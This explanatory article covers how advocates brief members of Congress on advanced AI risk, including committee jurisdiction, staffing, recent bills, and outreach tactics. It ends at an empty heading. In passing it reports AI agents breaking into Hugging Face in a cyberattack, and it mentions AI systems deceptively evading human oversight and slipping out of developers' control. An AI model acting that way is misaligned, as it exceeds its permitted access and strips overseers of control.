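# Briefing members of Congress on advanced AI risk when their committees do not handle AI

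## What a congressional briefing is, and which committees handle AI

A congressional briefing is a meeting or event, usually private, at which outsiders inform members of the United States Congress or their staff about a subject. It creates no official record and involves no vote. Companies, charities, universities and federal agencies all give briefings. Since 2023, advocates who think that highly capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe have also asked to give them. They approach both legislators whose committees write technology law and legislators who work mainly on issues such as school funding, farm programmes or union elections.

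Whether to brief a member of the agriculture committee about AI depends partly on how Congress divides its work. The House of Representatives has 435 voting members and the Senate has 100. Both chambers give most of the early work on a bill to committees, which are groups of members assigned to a set field. Under each chamber's rules, bills on a given subject go to the committee of jurisdiction for that subject. A legislator who sits on no committee of jurisdiction for AI is an off-committee member for that subject, however senior or interested.

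### Who works for a member

The Congressional Research Service (2012), Congress's own research agency, observed that a member's job has no written requirements, so members have wide freedom to set their own priorities and decide how to spend their time. Each member has a personal office, whose staff help with the job and work only for that member. *Congressional Staff* (Pontius and Bullock, 2003) lists the office's tasks: developing legislation, handling the press, answering mail, arranging appointments, and casework, which means helping residents deal with federal agencies.

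These offices are small. The average representative has 14 staffers and the average senator 30, according to the American Academy of Family Physicians' guide *Capitol Hill staff 101*. According to the House Office of Inspector General's *Feasibility of adjusting statutory limit on number of employees of member office* (2021), the law then capped a House office at 18 permanent employees and four additional ones, and about seven of a typical member's staff worked in the district. That leaves the average representative with roughly seven people in Washington to cover everything the federal government does, and some of them handle scheduling or the press.

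According to Heritage Action's *Meet your Member of Congress Staff*, a legislative director oversees the office's whole policy portfolio, and legislative assistants each handle particular issue areas. LegBranch's *Congressional Brain Drain* reports that the average legislative staffer works on two to six issue areas every day. An assistant may well be responsible for more subjects than they work on in a day. More than 65 percent of staff work 50 hours a week or more. Such figures are probably less reliable than they look, because busy people tend not to fill in questionnaires. For LegBranch's *Congressional Capacity Survey*, researchers wrote to 8,485 congressional staff in 2017 and got 441 answers.

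Committee staff work only on policy within the committee's field and tend to be experts in it. House committees average 68 staff members and Senate committees 46, by the AAFP's count. They prepare hearings, reports and markups, the sessions at which a committee amends a bill and decides whether to send it on. An advocate who wants to discuss AI with a member of the House Agriculture Committee will most likely meet a legislative assistant from the member's personal office, who covers AI among several other subjects, because the committee's own staff specialize in agricultural topics such as crop insurance.

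### Briefings, hearings and other meetings

A hearing is a formal committee session with invited witnesses. It is recorded, so anyone can look up what a witness said and hold them to it. At one hearing in January 2026, members of a House committee questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, about what the administration needed from Congress on AI. The committee later put together a package of ten bills that built on the hearing, according to Legis1, a commercial site that tracks legislation.

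A briefing leaves much less of a public record. In the spring of 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee attended one on jailbroken AI models, whose built-in safety limits someone has bypassed. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*, presenters showed the members how such a tool could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Afterwards, August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary", and Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, told reporters that Congress was "light years behind". The public knows about the session mainly because members chose to talk about it.

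That same week OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their newest models and the implications for cybersecurity. Staffers need a security clearance to attend a classified briefing, but members of Congress have access to classified information because of their office. Neither may repeat the classified parts in public, and a committee aide described the topics to Axios only in general terms. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chair, has also hosted private roundtables with technology and AI executives. A roundtable is an informal discussion among several guests and one or more legislators, without the formal testimony of a hearing.

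In a constituent meeting, residents of the member's own state or district explain what they want or ask for help. In *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, Wagstaff (2026) recalled meeting with constituents, companies and federal agencies for Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, whom she advised on AI in 2023 and 2024. Constituent meetings and briefings overlap in practice. Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher, urges scientists to write a one-page policy brief and deliver it to their legislators in person, which makes the visit both. Federal lobbying law may apply to either, depending on who speaks and who pays them.

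### What advocates mean by advanced AI risk

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that highly capable AI systems cause catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. In a case of misuse, somebody might, for example, use an AI system to break into the computers that run a power grid or to design a pathogen. Loss of control is possible because developers do not write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, and they cannot yet tell from those settings what aims, if any, the training has produced. If a system pursued aims its developers never intended, and was more capable than the people supervising it, those people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The worry is greatest about superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The ENFORCE Act, a bill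 that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced, covers both misuse and loss of control. It would let the President require export licences for AI systems that pose national security risks. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Primer for Congress* (2025), those risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and "deceptive evasion of human oversight".

Many of the people who built the field share the concern. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared computer science's Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contains no probability,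 date or remedy, which probably made it easier to sign but also means that legislators cannot use it to decide how to vote on a particular bill.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejects the extinction warnings and does not think today's language models lead to human-level intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by fairly ordinary means. Other critics, such as the researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already doing. Resistance in Congress is often less about whether the danger is real than about the downsides of regulation. Haley Stevens, a Democrat on the House Science Committee, worried in 2024 that actors within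 the Chinese Communist Party could outpace the United States, and the committee's spokeswoman said members had heard concerns about stifling innovation (Government Technology, *More Than 120 AI Bills Currently Processing in Congress*).

By 2026 part of the argument about AI risk rested on existing products rather than forecasts. Anthropic held back a model called Mythos Preview from public release because it could quickly find and exploit critical security flaws, and OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. Both decisions concern misuse, so a person can accept them and still doubt that humans will lose control of an AI system. Government has nonetheless begun to treat the most capable systems as a separate subject. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 includes an AI Futures Steering Committee, which Wagstaff classes as risk mitigation, and the Congressional Research Service's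 *Artificial Intelligence* list includes a paper that explains an executive order on controlling advanced AI.

### How a bill reaches a committee

When a representative introduces a bill, the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official acting for the Speaker, decides which committees receive it. The decision rests mainly on House Rule X, which assigns each committee its subjects in broad terms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, the Parliamentarian refers a bill, as far as is feasible, to every committee whose subjects it touches, so one bill often goes to several. The Speaker designates the committee that covers the main subject as primary, and the others are to act only on the parts in their own field. No single committee covers all of AI. The same is true of roads, which the agency's analyst uses as an example. The Transportation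 Committee handles construction, Appropriations the annual funding, Ways and Means the revenue, and Energy and Commerce vehicle safety.

The Senate normally sends a bill to the one committee whose subject predominates in it. The House also follows precedent. Once it has referred a bill to a committee, later bills of the same type go there too, even if the first referral was an uncorrected error. Precedent matters for AI because Rule X does not mention AI by name. Committees also have oversight jurisdiction, the authority to hold hearings and investigate how laws in their field are working. Some committees read that authority broadly, so a committee can hold a hearing on AI without ever having received an AI bill.

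A single AI bill can go to many House committees. Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in April 2026. The House referred it to the Science Committee and, in addition, to Energy and Commerce, Agriculture, Oversight and Government Reform, Education and Workforce, Judiciary, and Ways and Means. The referral does not match provisions to committees, but most of the pairings are easy to guess. The bill would coordinate research between the Department of Agriculture and the National Science Foundation, prepare school teachers for AI, create a tax credit, and let people sue over faked intimate images.

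### Which committees handle AI

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes a guide for congressional staff on the committees that deal with AI. The May 2026 edition lists eight Senate committees and seven House committees.

| Field | Senate committee | House committee | AI matters within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce and science | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology; Energy and Commerce | Technical standards and model testing, research funding, consumer protection |
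| Homeland security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland Security | Cybersecurity; in the Senate, also the government's own purchases of AI |
| Courts and law | Judiciary | Judiciary | Copyright, civil rights, proposals to license powerful AI |
| Defence | Armed Services | Armed Services | Military AI, through the annual defence authorisation act |
| Foreign affairs and export controls | Foreign Relations; Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs | Treaties and alliances; export controls, which belong to Banking in the Senate |
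| Energy | Energy and Natural Resources | Energy and Commerce; Science, Space, and Technology | National laboratories, research, electricity demand |
| Intelligence | Intelligence | Intelligence | AI in the intelligence agencies |

Based on counts by topic, most AI bills appear to fall under the first row. In 2024 *MIT Technology Review* sorted more than 120 AI bills by the subject Congress had assigned them, and Government Technology republished the results. Science, technology and communications came first at 28 percent, followed by commerce at 22, government operations at 18 and national security at 9. Labour and employment accounted for 2 percent. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced five AI bills that July, and the House Science Committee advanced nine in September.

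The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* counted 147 AI-related laws and parts of laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025, of which 111 came from defence authorisation acts. By that measure, the Armed Services committees have produced most federal AI law. Much of it concerns how the armed forces use AI, for example in a pilot programme for planning aerial refuelling.

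The Future of Life Institute's guide does not mention the House Education and Workforce Committee or the Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee (HELP). Education and Workforce covers schools and universities, job training, wages, workplace safety, unions and workplace pensions. HELP covers largely the same subjects, plus public health and medical research, which in the House belong mostly to Energy and Commerce.

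### Whether a labour committee is unrelated to AI

Both committees' work involves AI. Three recent Senate bills in American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* were referred only to HELP. Josh Hawley's would make large employers report layoffs and hiring that result from AI. Jim Banks's would fund better forecasts of which occupations AI will disrupt, and would make employers disclose when AI is a substantial factor in a mass layoff. Mark Warner's would set up a voluntary program for AI companies to share data with the Department of Labor on how people use their products at work. A senator on HELP who works on automation is therefore working on AI policy, and has a vote on whether these bills advance out of committee.

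These bills, however, concern what AI does to jobs, and they would apply in much the same way if AI never became dangerous. Bills about the most capable systems themselves go to other committees. PolicySoup's *H.R. 9925 (119th)* (2026) lists the referral of one such bill, introduced in July 2026 to provide for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, to Energy and Commerce and to Science. The House did not refer it to Education and Workforce. So a member can sit on a committee with jurisdiction over AI and employment and still be an off-committee member for advanced AI risk. Most of the confusion over the word "unrelated" comes from treating these two subjects as one.

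Some cases are hard to classify even with that distinction. The American Leadership in AI Act would protect AI company employees who report wrongdoing from retaliation, and the Department of Labor would have a role in enforcing this. Whistleblower protection is ordinary labour law, but it is also one of the few ways outsiders could learn that a company had ignored a dangerous result. HELP is responsible for public health, so it has some claim on a bill about pathogens designed with AI. Agriculture's link to the same act looks much weaker, since research coordination between two agencies gives the committee no say over how anyone builds or tests a model.

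House leaders have treated AI as a subject for nearly all members. Their bipartisan AI task force, which reported in December 2024, had 24 members from 20 committees, according to a statement by Lieu and Obernolte carried by PYMNTS. The Federal Bar Association's *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence* counts more than two dozen congressional committees with jurisdiction over AI issues, compared with the Future of Life Institute's count of fifteen.

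### How much congressional offices know about AI

Few people in these offices have a technical background in AI. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning think tank, said in mid-2026 that staffers repeatedly tell him their boss wants to do something on AI but has given no other direction. He sees a shortage of technical talent across Congress, and a worse one on the right. His remarks appear in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, a survey of attempts to close the gap.

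Congress once had a body for this purpose, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. Over 23 years the office produced some 750 reports for committees before Republicans under Newt Gingrich abolished it in the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, started a science and technology team in 2019 that has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, another think tank, calls that team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

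Fellowships fill part of this gap. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in congressional offices, and in 2023 it assembled a "rapid response" group of six for AI. Wagstaff, one of the six, had a panel interview on 15 August, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington later that month. In Kelly's office she analysed AI bills, drafted ideas for new ones and trained colleagues to use AI. She also covered NASA, commercial space and aviation. Offices want more fellows than they can get, and she counted 36 AAAS congressional fellows for about 90 openings. TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship also place technologists on Capitol Hill, and FAI runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff.

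Training courses are shorter and reach more people. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI taught 28 staffers at a three-day workshop in the summer of 2023. Akin's *Congressional Staff Briefed on AI at Stanford* (2023) mentions staffers who worked for Ted Lieu, for Senator Rick Scott, and for committees on commerce, foreign affairs and strategic competition with China. The list is partial, but it suggests that the training reached people whose work already related to AI.

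The fellowships' funding has drawn criticism. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices. The foundation was funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and gave heavily to work on catastrophic AI risk, and critics saw the fellowships as a way for one school of thought to place its people near legislators. That December *Politico* reported that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google were among the funders of the AAAS group, which raised the opposite suspicion, that the industry was helping to staff its own regulators. Neither report showed that a fellow had changed a bill to suit a donor. An office that turns the fellows away still has to learn about AI from someone, often from companies, whose briefings are free. According to Transformer, Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and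 Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million.

Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, but he asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. Zach Graves, a colleague of Hammond's, estimates that an equivalent of the old technology office would now cost close to $100 million a year. Kosar says few members will argue for the spending because voters tend to assume Congress already has too many staff.

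## Why advocates brief legislators outside the AI committees

Advocates give four reasons to brief members of Congress on advanced AI even when their committees do not handle it: every member has powers worth influencing, few members know the subject, AI now affects every committee's field, and acting on AI is politically safer for members whose colleagues also understand the danger. All four are at least partly true. People who would rather concentrate on a few committees mostly dispute how much briefing these reasons justify, because those committees stop most bills and advocates can hold only a limited number of meetings.

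### What any member can do

Any representative or senator can introduce a bill on any subject. They can also cosponsor a colleague's bill, sign letters to agencies and companies, question officials who appear before their own committee, and vote on bills that reach the floor (the full chamber). They can also talk to colleagues, which leaves no record and may matter more than any of these.

A committee cannot pass a bill by itself. In the summer of 2026, the Energy and Commerce Committee voted 52 to 0 for a bill on data centres and electricity prices, according to the committee's *The House Committee on Energy and Commerce Advances 17 Bills*. If all 435 representatives vote, a bill needs 218 votes on the floor, so this one would need another 166.

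Members outside the AI committees have also led on AI. In July 2026 Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). Moran sits on Ways and Means, the tax committee, as does Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. In November Moran, Beyer and George Whitesides of California launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group with no formal power over bills. It had more than two dozen House members within the month and plans to help write AI legislation (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

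Members can also use their existing committee seats to address AI. Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI's chief executive for a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. He asked 16 questions about the July cyberattack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

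None of these powers can make a committee act. The House numbers its bills roughly in order of introduction, and a bill from 23 July 2026 became H.R. 9925, so representatives had introduced nearly 10,000 bills with five months of the two-year Congress left. By a common rule of thumb, about nine bills in ten die in committee. Each committee's chair, a member of the majority party, decides which bills get a hearing or a markup. Jay Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Education and Workforce Committee in May 2025. Broadband Breakfast found that neither it nor the American Leadership in AI Act had received a markup by late November 2026.

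Advocates who persuade a majority of a committee may still need its chair to schedule a vote. Republicans have a 12 to 11 majority on the Senate's HELP Committee, but two of them cosponsor a bill to speed up first contracts between employers and new unions, so the bill would probably pass if the committee voted on it. As of early December, the chair, Bill Cassidy, had not scheduled a vote, according to The National Law Review's *Beltway Buzz, December 4, 2026* (2026).

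### Knowledge and the reasons members take part

Advocates expect to teach more to a member who has never thought about advanced AI than to one who has already heard from several AI companies and think tanks. They are probably right, but this does not mean the uninformed member should learn more, because Congress depends on members studying different subjects. A representative who focuses on crop insurance will usually take advice on AI from a colleague she trusts. House Republicans can turn to Obernolte, a computer engineer with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence, so spending an hour improving his understanding could help inform dozens of members.

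In *Participation in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Richard Hall used committee records and staff interviews to study who did the work on bills in three House committees (Agriculture, Education and Labor, and Energy and Commerce). Most members of a committee did little on most of its bills. Those who took part tended to have a particular reason to, such as an effect on their district or a long-held policy interest, and tended to have the staff or subcommittee post that made taking part easier. Hall concluded that votes are a poor guide to who shaped a law, since members who vote the same way can differ greatly in how much they care and how much work they do.

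Both sides of the argument over breadth can use Hall's account. A member of Energy and Commerce may never spend much time on AI, so an advocate who meets only members of the relevant committees will waste many of those meetings. An off-committee member with a strong interest may do more. But Hall's account also implies that off-committee members lack more than information. A briefing makes it easier for them to take part, but it can't easily give them a reason to. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who calls catastrophic AI risk his own priority, represents much of Silicon Valley, so he hardly needed an outsider to tell him that AI matters to his district.

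On this reading, most of the members an advocate meets will do nothing, and broad briefing works best as a way to find the few who already have a reason to act. Hall's evidence is more than thirty years old, though, and party leaders now control much more of what reaches the floor than they did then, which probably makes finding an enthusiastic backbencher less useful.

### Whether AI belongs to every committee

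One week in July 2026 gives some support to the claim that AI concerns every committee. Education and Workforce took up a bill on teaching AI literacy in schools and held a hearing on AI and jobs, according to EIN Presswire's *Committee Cliff Notes* (2026), a recap from House Republicans. Energy and Commerce sent the full House a bill to protect families from the energy costs of AI data centres. The Science Committee passed a bill to strengthen the American role in writing global AI standards, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Legislation*. The Agriculture Committee, however, spent the week on sports betting markets and the Forest Service.

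None of those bills would stop a company from building a dangerous system. A member who learns from a briefing that AI matters to schools might respond by sponsoring a literacy bill, which would achieve very little for someone worried about human extinction. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, declines to support policies that do not address the extinction risk, such as moratoriums on data centres.

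A better reason to think AI concerns every member is that many voters say it affects their vote. In one exit poll from the November 2026 midterms, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That gives a member of the Agriculture Committee a reason to take a position on AI. But we can't tell from this figure how many of those voters were thinking about loss of control and how many about their electricity bills.

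### Safety in numbers

A legislator who says in public that AI might kill everyone risks much less ridicule if many others have already said it. When ControlAI began contacting British legislators in December 2024, Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI, according to an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by lgonza. The post's writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declare this conflict of interest. If many members of Congress privately share the worry and are waiting for others to speak, informing a lot of them could change what Congress does even if no single member has much power.

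Private briefings produce this effect only if members then take a public step, such as a signature, a speech or a cosponsorship. Otherwise, ten members can each leave a briefing convinced and still believe they are alone, because it creates no record that the other nine could see.

Public support from colleagues can also make some members less comfortable with an issue. In September 2026, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. Their letter made the issue safer for other Democrats, but a Republican may well have concluded that it was now a Democratic issue. A letter with five signatures from each party would have been more reassuring to that Republican.

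### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* makes the most explicit argument for briefing people widely. Under the plan, campaigners first design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. These include a ban on deliberately developing superintelligence, a ban on precursors such as automated AI research, a licensing system for advanced AI, and a requirement that companies demonstrate, before running a system, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Campaigners then "inform every relevant person in the democratic process", including legislators, officials, journalists and civil society, and ask each to take a stance. Anyone can take part without ControlAI's permission.

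In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI argues that earlier efforts relied too much on placing trusted people in influential jobs at AI companies and in government. In its view, allies end up competing for the few such jobs, and secrecy keeps these plans from growing. A briefing campaign can use more people and money without its members competing with one another, because there is always another legislator to inform. The next legislator it approaches can also see who has already given public support. ControlAI also considers it more democratic to tell elected officials openly what one believes than to steer them through well-placed advisers.

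The point about democracy is valid whether or not the plan works, but the point about scale depends on how large the campaign is. By lgonza's count, about 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 offices in roughly nine months. At ten offices a month, a first meeting with all 535 would take about four and a half years, longer than two Congresses. A campaign of that size has to choose whom to see first, and "every relevant person" doesn't specify an order. ControlAI's *How to Help* tells volunteers to start by identifying the officials "most relevant to AI policy and regulation", which in Congress would mean those on the committees of jurisdiction.

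### The cost of an hour

When professional advocates in Washington spend an hour with an off-committee member, they give up an hour they could have spent with a committee chair or the chair's staff. This tradeoff hardly matters for volunteers, because most offices give priority to their own constituents and volunteers can't choose which members represent them.

Whether an advocate should concentrate on a committee chair depends on how likely the chair is to grant a serious conversation. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chair's support is worth fifty times an ordinary member's, and that either would be equally likely to agree after such a conversation. If one request in a hundred leads to a serious conversation with a chair, and one in two does with an ordinary member, the two kinds of request are worth the same. If the chair is much easier to reach than that, requests to the chair are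 worth far more. If the advocate can't reach the chair at all, the chair's power shouldn't affect how the advocate spends their time.

Asking for a meeting also takes much less time than holding one. It makes sense for advocates to ask the chairs, the senior minority members and their committee staff first, take whatever meetings they offer, and fill the remaining time with other offices. A fifth meeting with the same committee aide may well achieve less than a first meeting with someone new.

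### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

The main House proposal on advanced AI in 2026 shows where an off-committee member can affect a bill. On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before introducing a bill. *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) invited comments from experts and the public. The 269-page draft had titles on frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

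The draft's safety rules would have required large developers to be audited twice a year by licensed private organisations, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Zweifel-Keegan pointed out in *A view from DC* that the draft would not have given any agency the power to block a release. It would also have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan had already faced significant pushback over preemption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

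**Cosponsorship.** Four other members joined the release, and Zweifel-Keegan noted that two of them, Scott Franklin and Suhas Subramanyam, were not on Energy and Commerce. Both had taken seats on the Science Committee at the start of this Congress, so they were not complete outsiders. Members were equally free to oppose the draft, and the House Democratic Commission on AI, a party group rather than a committee, did so within hours.

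As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters split the legislation into 11 bills, each for the committee that covered its subject. The safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, a July bill referred only to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Splitting the package made it easier to advance. But members of the Education and Workforce Committee, which would have had jurisdiction over one part of a single bill, had no formal say over the provisions on catastrophic risk.

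The Science Committee cleared the bills assigned to it in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September. That month, Obernolte hoped that Energy and Commerce would hold a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November. Two months later, he still described major pieces as waiting for House action, though he thought Congress could finish that year (Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026)). Committee approval was necessary but far from sufficient, because the Speaker decided whether to hold a floor vote. The 107 Democrats who wrote to him were using one of the few tools they had.

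**Floor amendment.** Any member can propose an amendment to a bill when it comes to the floor. An off-committee member who dislikes the FRONTIER Act's preemption could offer the version Trahan outlined in November, which keeps state laws that are more protective than the federal one. *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) compares the two. On most major bills, however, the House Rules Committee, which the Speaker's party dominates, decides which amendments the chamber will consider. Several Democrats offered amendments to a permitting bill there in late November, and the committee rejected every one, according to *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* (Neenan, 2026).

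If a House committee has held a bill for 30 legislative days, which are roughly the days on which the House meets, members can use a **discharge petition** to bring it to the floor. The petition succeeds once 218 members have signed. An off-committee member's signature counts as much as a chair's, so support from many members matters more here than at any other stage. In November 2025, members used a petition to force a vote on releasing government files about Jeffrey Epstein, which the Speaker had resisted. The method is slow, and petitions expire at the end of each Congress. The FRONTIER Act arrived in late July of an election year, which left little time.

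The draft would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, $100 million a year. Congress normally sets such a figure in one bill and supplies the money in another, so members of the Appropriations committees could influence how much the centre received, if anything. Franklin sits on House Appropriations, which makes him more useful to the proposal than his absence from Energy and Commerce suggests. Timing also matters because House appropriators finished committee work on all twelve of their annual bills by the end of June, some weeks before Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act.

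**The annual defence bill.** Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year for half a century, so members try to attach other bills to it. Diana DeGette, a Colorado Democrat who was about to leave Congress, told reporters that she was "laser-focused" on finding any year-end package to carry her own bills (Aspen Public Radio, *Colorado congressional members make a last push in lame duck session*, 2026). In early December, three bills restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China were on course to be added to the 2026 defence bill. Leaders of both chambers had agreed, but the sponsors still needed approval from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He was the last to approve (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Attaching a bill to the defence act avoids a separate floor vote, but the chair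 of the committee responsible for its subject may still have to agree.

### New committees in January 2027

Committee assignments last for one Congress, and a new Congress begins in January 2027. In each chamber, the parties propose assignments for their members and the chamber approves them. Most returning members keep their committee seats, but more assignments than usual will change after the 2026 elections because Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Democrats will chair every committee and hold a larger share of the seats on each, and many of those seats will go to new members of Congress or to members who now sit on other committees.

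An advocate who met only the AI committees in 2026 will therefore have to start again with some of them. DeGette and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, sit on Energy and Commerce and are leaving Congress. Cassidy, whose consent mattered so much on HELP, lost his primary. Some off-committee members who took a briefing in 2026 will take over seats like these. Any particular member is unlikely to do so, though, so turnover is a better argument for briefing new members and those seeking a transfer than for briefing everyone.

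House Democrats have also considered a select committee on AI, a temporary body with the power to compel testimony. Party leaders could appoint members from almost any committee. By November, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. In January, Lieu, one of the idea's main supporters, becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the House. The position will probably give him more influence over when his kill switch bill gets a vote than a seat on the Homeland Security Committee would.

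## Requesting the meeting and running it

A staffer will usually be the first to read a meeting request. Public advice about requesting and running meetings comes mostly from a few people who have held many of them. The fullest American account is Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a written interview about the 50 to 70 meetings that Akash, who also posts as Orpheus16, held in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). The fullest British account is *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, in which Leticia García Martínez of ControlAI describes briefings she gave between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Both are judging their own work, and neither compared one method with another. The evidence on who gets access to an office is better because it includes an experiment with 191 House offices.

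### Finding the right staffer

Akash ranks the people in a typical office from most to least influential: the chief of staff, the legislative director, legislative assistants, legislative correspondents (who mostly answer policy mail), and interns and fellows. He met mostly with legislative assistants and correspondents, and with a few legislative directors. The ranking is only a rough guide, because each member runs their office as they like. If a member trusts a fellow on AI, that fellow may have more influence than the legislative director.

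For a member of an education committee, the best first contact is usually the assistant who covers technology. The assistant who covers schools will know more about the member's main interests but probably does not handle AI safety bills. Anyone can phone the office and ask who handles AI. To see the member in person, an advocate writes to the scheduler, who manages the member's calendar but may well pass the request to the same technology assistant.

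### The first email

Akash sent one short email to a long list of technology staffers. It had a bullet point or two about CAIS and another about the comments he was drafting for a Commerce Department agency, which had asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable. Many staffers replied, and he doubts he could have got as many meetings on any other subject. Offices were curious about AI in the spring of 2023, and few had settled views. They are probably still curious, but they now hear from many more people who want to discuss AI.

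García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians who had already shown an interest in AI. This was slow and did not reach many people, so she tried writing to the rest, and more of them accepted than she expected. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI's British campaign had held more than 160 meetings, almost entirely through cold outreach, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Neither García Martínez nor Akash reports how many emails went unanswered, so a newcomer cannot work out from their accounts how many to send.

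Constituents should say where they live in the first line and write the message themselves. Staffers tend to value a personal letter far more than a template with a new name at the bottom, according to *Talking to Congress*, a post based on ten discussions with current and former congressional staff and about 50 hours of research.

A request to the office of a House Education and Workforce Committee member might read:

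> **Subject:** Meeting request from Millbrook residents about advanced AI
>
> Dear Ms. Ortiz,
>
> I teach chemistry at Millbrook High School and live in the Congresswoman's district. Two other residents and I would like to meet with you for 30 minutes during the week of March 8, in person or by video.
>
> We want to discuss the risk that very capable AI systems could help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack, or could slip out of their developers' control. I realize that this is not the main work of the Education and Workforce Committee. We are writing because the Congresswoman will vote on AI bills whichever committee they come from.
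>
> One of us works in computer security and can answer technical questions. I have attached a one-page summary with sources, and we would like your opinion on one specific proposal.
>
> Would Tuesday or Wednesday afternoon work?
>
> Thank you,
> Maria Keller
> (street address and phone number)

The email states the meeting's real subject. An offer to discuss AI in classrooms might get more replies from this office, but the staffer could reasonably feel misled. An advocate from outside the district would replace the first sentence with one about their organisation and why it knows the subject.

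### Following up

García Martínez follows up relentlessly because, in her experience, a parliamentarian who ignores two emails is often just busy, and success depends on being at the top of the inbox at the right moment. Nobody has been angry with her for following up, and some have thanked her. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who find an advocate irritating can keep ignoring her. Her advice never to scold anyone for a slow reply seems safe in any legislature.

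In the House experiment, the organisation requesting the meetings emailed each office and sent one follow-up email if it had no reply after three business days. About half of the offices offered a meeting in response to these emails. The researchers thought phone calls or visits would have secured more meetings, but ruled them out because the organisation's staff might have treated some offices differently from others. Advocates who are not running an experiment do not have this reason to stop at two emails, so they can also call or visit.

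### Whether donors get better access

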